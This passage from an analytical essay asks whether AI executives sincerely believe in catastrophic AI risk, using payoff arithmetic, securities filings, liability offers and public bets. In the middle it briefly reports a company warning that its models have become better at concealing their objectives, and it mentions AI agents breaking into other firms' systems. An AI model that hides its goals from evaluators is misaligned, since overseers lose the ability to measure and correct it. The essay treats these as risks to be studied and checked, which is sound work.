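If both labs are racing, a believer who stops alone lowers his payoff from −10 to −18, because he gives up his whole business and reduces the risk by only two percentage points. A coordinated slowdown would raise his payoff from −10 to −2. He therefore keeps building and asks for a slowdown, as Amodei does. A pretender wouldn't stop alone either, so the test that Sacks and Huang propose can't distinguish believers from pretenders.

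A binding slowdown better separates the believer from the pretender. The pretender would drop from 10 to 8 and would want to cheat, because he gets 15 if only his rival slows down. The believer gets −3 by cheating and −2 by keeping his word, so he would welcome inspectors. But if a slowdown let both labs cut spending without losing customers, it might be worth 12 to a pretender, and he would ask for one too. The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit suspect this.

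### When does the reply become an excuse?

The coordination argument depends heavily on the numbers. If a catastrophe were as bad to the believer as losing 1,000 units, stopping alone would be worth −180 to him and racing −190, so he should stop. Someone who says that humanity's survival matters vastly more than his company can't justify racing merely by pointing out that stopping alone would reduce the risk only slightly.

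Amodei needs the stronger claim that the world would be no safer, or even less safe, if Anthropic stopped. He makes it, arguing that careful companies raise the industry's standards and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If stopping while competitors kept building AI would raise the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 21 percent, someone who sincerely believed in that risk should continue, however much he cared about humanity.

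The main question is whether Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes everyone safer. Amodei admits "being ahead also accelerates the field", and says Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to justify the speed. He also writes that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

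The reply becomes an excuse if a lab also refuses the steps it could take alone without falling too far behind. A lab with a long lead can pause for a month without losing first place, and any lab can let inspectors in or test its models more thoroughly. Anthropic has taken several such steps, though it could probably wait longer than 14 days without falling too far behind.

The reply that rivals insist on racing also weakens as those rivals agree to slow down. Once Altman, Hassabis and Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's call, none of the four could plausibly say that all the others insisted on racing. They could still point to Meta, Chinese developers and antitrust law. If Congress passed a binding limit on American labs, foreign competition would be the only remaining reason to race, and a lab that then looked for loopholes would have shown that it had wanted to race all along.

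A promise to stop later can be an excuse as well. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic concluded that it could not build AI safely, "we would stop", but he didn't say what evidence would lead him to that conclusion. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". Anthropic might therefore miss the evidence that ought to make it stop. The promise would be more credible if Amodei named in advance a test result that would halt training, and let outside evaluators decide whether a model had produced it.

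### What companies tell their investors

A company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face lawsuits, so we might expect more honesty there than in an interview. In its filing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that a disaster might be too large for the insurance industry to cover. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages on risk in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's.

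Most of those pages concern ordinary business problems, such as losing staff or running short of computing power. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because such documents are meant to help people decide whether to buy shares.

Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of. If a company leaves out a serious risk and it comes true, shareholders may sue, while including a warning does the company little harm and helps it in court. Anthropic's lawyers had a further reason. If they had left out a danger that Amodei, the chief executive, describes in public, any shareholder who later sued would have quoted him. The filing would probably have included the warning whether or not he was sincere.

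Companies whose leaders don't talk about catastrophe are under less pressure to mention it in their annual reports. In its annual report for 2024, Meta listed misinformation, bias and privacy breaches among the risks of its AI work. Nvidia warned in its report for the year to January 2025 that controversy over AI's effects on privacy, jobs and human rights could hurt its reputation. Neither company discussed human extinction in these reports. Both reports came out before AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems, so later ones may go further.

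This silence is common. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. The sample excluded Anthropic and OpenAI because neither was publicly listed. Saeri and colleagues caution that a company may manage a risk without disclosing it, or disclose one without doing anything about it. So neither Meta's silence nor Anthropic's warning proves what its managers fear.

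The tone of Anthropic's filing is more revealing than its mention of extinction. Mowshowitz finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem and plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety. This counts against the theory that Amodei warns of catastrophe to impress investors, since we would then expect the most dramatic warnings in the document written for them. But the tone is also unflattering to Anthropic, because a company that accepts large costs for safety should want its new owners to know.

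Ortutay reads the filing differently, writing that AI's enormous risk, along with its enormous potential, is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. The founders' letter to shareholders supports this, since it presents avoiding the dangers as one of the company's reasons for existing. But the letter advertises Anthropic as the careful company, which could appeal to readers who don't think extinction is likely.

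### How could a skeptic prove his doubt?

Skeptics have a harder time sending a costly signal, because acting on their view means carrying on with a profitable business. Huang would sell chips whether or not he was sincere. Even Meta's enormous spending on data centres shows only that Zuckerberg expects AI to be valuable, which Amodei expects too.

A skeptic could instead accept a loss that would occur only if he were wrong. Suppose a company promised to pay $10 billion if one of its models caused a disaster that killed more than 1,000 people within five years. An executive who put the chance at 0.01 percent would expect to lose $1 million, a small price for the public's trust. One who privately put it at 5 percent would expect to lose $500 million and would probably refuse.

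Huang and Zuckerberg both mention liability, but only the kind that the law already imposes. Huang told Klein that careless labs could face civil and even criminal penalties. Pointing this out exposes them to no extra liability. They would send a real signal by accepting more, for instance by paying for harm even when nobody could prove negligence. Meta's Llama licences instead disclaimed liability, as software licences usually do. Meta also opposed SB 1047, but so did OpenAI, whose chief executive had called AI a threat to humanity's existence.

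A bet could also show sincere belief. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, but the person who fears it can be paid up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. Huang told CBS that there was no chance of the world ending in 2030, so by his own estimate he would be certain to double his money on the same terms. But he is so rich that losing even a large bet would hardly hurt him, and the bet would not test his view of the decades after 2030.

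Bets on smaller events would be more useful, because both sides could learn from the result. A skeptic might bet that no AI agent acting without human instructions will cause more than $1 billion of damage before 2029. If he lost, he would have to explain why he still expected later failures to be harmless.

If Huang, Zuckerberg or Mensch has made such a bet or accepted extra liability, it has attracted little attention. That is only weak evidence of insincerity, because hardly any executives do such things. Suppose 5 percent of sincere skeptics and 1 percent of pretenders would make a public bet. If we start out 50 percent confident that an executive is sincere, seeing no bet lowers our confidence only to about 49 percent.

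Yann LeCun has come closer than most skeptics to backing his view with something he could lose. He left Meta and staked years of work on a different approach, which would have been foolish if he secretly expected language models to reach human-level intelligence. His choice is good evidence that he believes they can't. It is weaker evidence about whether he thinks the machines he hopes to build would be safe.
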